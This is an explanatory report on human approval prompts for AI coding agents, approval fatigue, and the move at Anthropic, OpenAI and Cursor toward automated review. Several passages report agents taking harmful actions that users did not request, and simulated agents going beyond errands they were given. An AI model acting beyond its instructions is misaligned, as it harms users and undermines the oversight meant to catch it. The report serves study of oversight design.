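| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

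Using both human approval and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. In terms of the insurer's calculation, a company that kept human approval on top of the check would pay for every click and catch about one extra dangerous command in 175. It might catch fewer, because people may review commands less carefully when they know software is also checking them.

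The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, but unless Anthropic placed the dangerous prompt at random, part of the drop may come from differences between the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late. Developers can face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, according to Anthropic.

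The 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would catch a command that threatened their own company. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code or customers of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the result while announcing that it would replace human approval with the automated check.

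Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. These users had something to lose, but they chose their own settings and tasks, and a model rather than a person judged the harm, so the comparison can't show that the type of review caused the difference.

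An independent experiment found people much better at refusing. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of errands such as payments and emails. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action individually stopped about 60% of those seven. They did slightly better than an automated reviewer, but the difference could be due to chance.

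Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language and should have refused more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Real coding is more like Anthropic's test in this respect, because dangerous commands are rare.

Another group in Yan's experiment could set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could choose whether the agent should always go ahead, never go ahead or ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then let through about 60% of the actions that went beyond the request, mostly by approving them when asked. Like respondents in the surveys of AI preferences, these people wanted to keep the decision, but choosing "ask" protected them less than choosing "never" would have.

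### The same habits at other companies

OpenAI observed similar behaviour among users of its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent prompts frustrate people, who then switch to a mode with no enforced limits or approve commands they don't fully understand. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", a programming language that can do almost anything on a computer.

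OpenAI responded by offering automated review in April 2026. Sessions in that mode stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval. By the end of the month, automated review accounted for most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by text processed.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes the same problem at Cursor, another coding tool, where "people stop reading carefully" after enough prompts. Cursor made automated review the default for new users, and only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user at all. Neither company says how often its users refused a prompt, so Anthropic's 97% has no direct comparison.

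### How the default changed

Anthropic moved from human approval to automated review in less than a year:

- **24 March 2026.** Anthropic released automated review, which it calls auto mode, as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the existing default, which asked about every file change and command, as "purposefully conservative".
- **10 July.** All Claude Code users could now choose auto mode.
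- **14 August.** Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscription plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*.
- **22 October.** Anthropic announced that from the following week auto mode would also be the default in most of its other Claude apps on these plans.
- **By early December.** Auto mode was the starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, whatever the customer's plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

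In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip every check. For someone who approved each action carefully, Anthropic wrote, it was "arguably a regression", because auto mode's check had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default for both groups. It had improved the check by then, and its tests suggested that few people were careful. But someone who does read every command may be worse off unless she changes the setting back.

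### Who made the choice

On 14 August, users who had never chosen a setting saw a notice, and their new sessions then started in auto mode. Those who had chosen a different setting might be asked once whether to switch. Nothing changed where a company's administrator had already fixed the default. Anyone else could return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut.

Anthropic decided that users who never changed the setting would be in the loop before August and out of it afterwards, so their behavior in either period is weak evidence of whether they wanted control. The clearest evidence comes from users who changed how approvals worked. Before August, many of them skipped the checks or wrote broad rules. Knowing how many users have since gone back to manual approval would be just as informative.

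Users helped bring about the change. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Automated review gave those engineers a safeguard where they might otherwise have had none.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons. It reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, although those users may have been more productive anyway. It also says the mode makes its models more practical for tasks that run for hours, and it earns money when people use those models. In February it had advised policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The later test supports that advice, but Anthropic would benefit from it whether or not the test did.

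At work, the employer may make the choice instead of the vendor or the programmer. The health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, while other administrators can switch the mode off for everyone. Like the shop's manager, an employer can gain control over how its staff use an agent by deciding how many decisions the staff make. The self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight. Its staff review the results in the morning, but if they are asleep while an agent works, they are out of the loop for what it does during that time.

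Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put much of the blame on how companies design the agents. They argue that companies tell users to check an agent's work but give them little help doing so. Like Bainbridge, they warn that overseers lose skills as they rely on automation. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and clearer displays, and employers to rotate people who supervise agents and train them to recognise fatigue. On this view, the 97% approval rate is evidence that the prompts were bad, not that people can't oversee an agent.

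Developers seem to want fewer prompts, about more important things. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when their instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers oversee agents through many small practices, from setup and planning to checking the work afterwards.

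Showing fewer prompts may not be enough, however. Even early in a session, before fatigue had much time to build up, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants stopped far more of the actions they should have refused when they could read a plain description of what each one would do. The two experiments differ in too many ways to credit the wording alone, but people who can't understand the prompts have only formal control, however few prompts they see.
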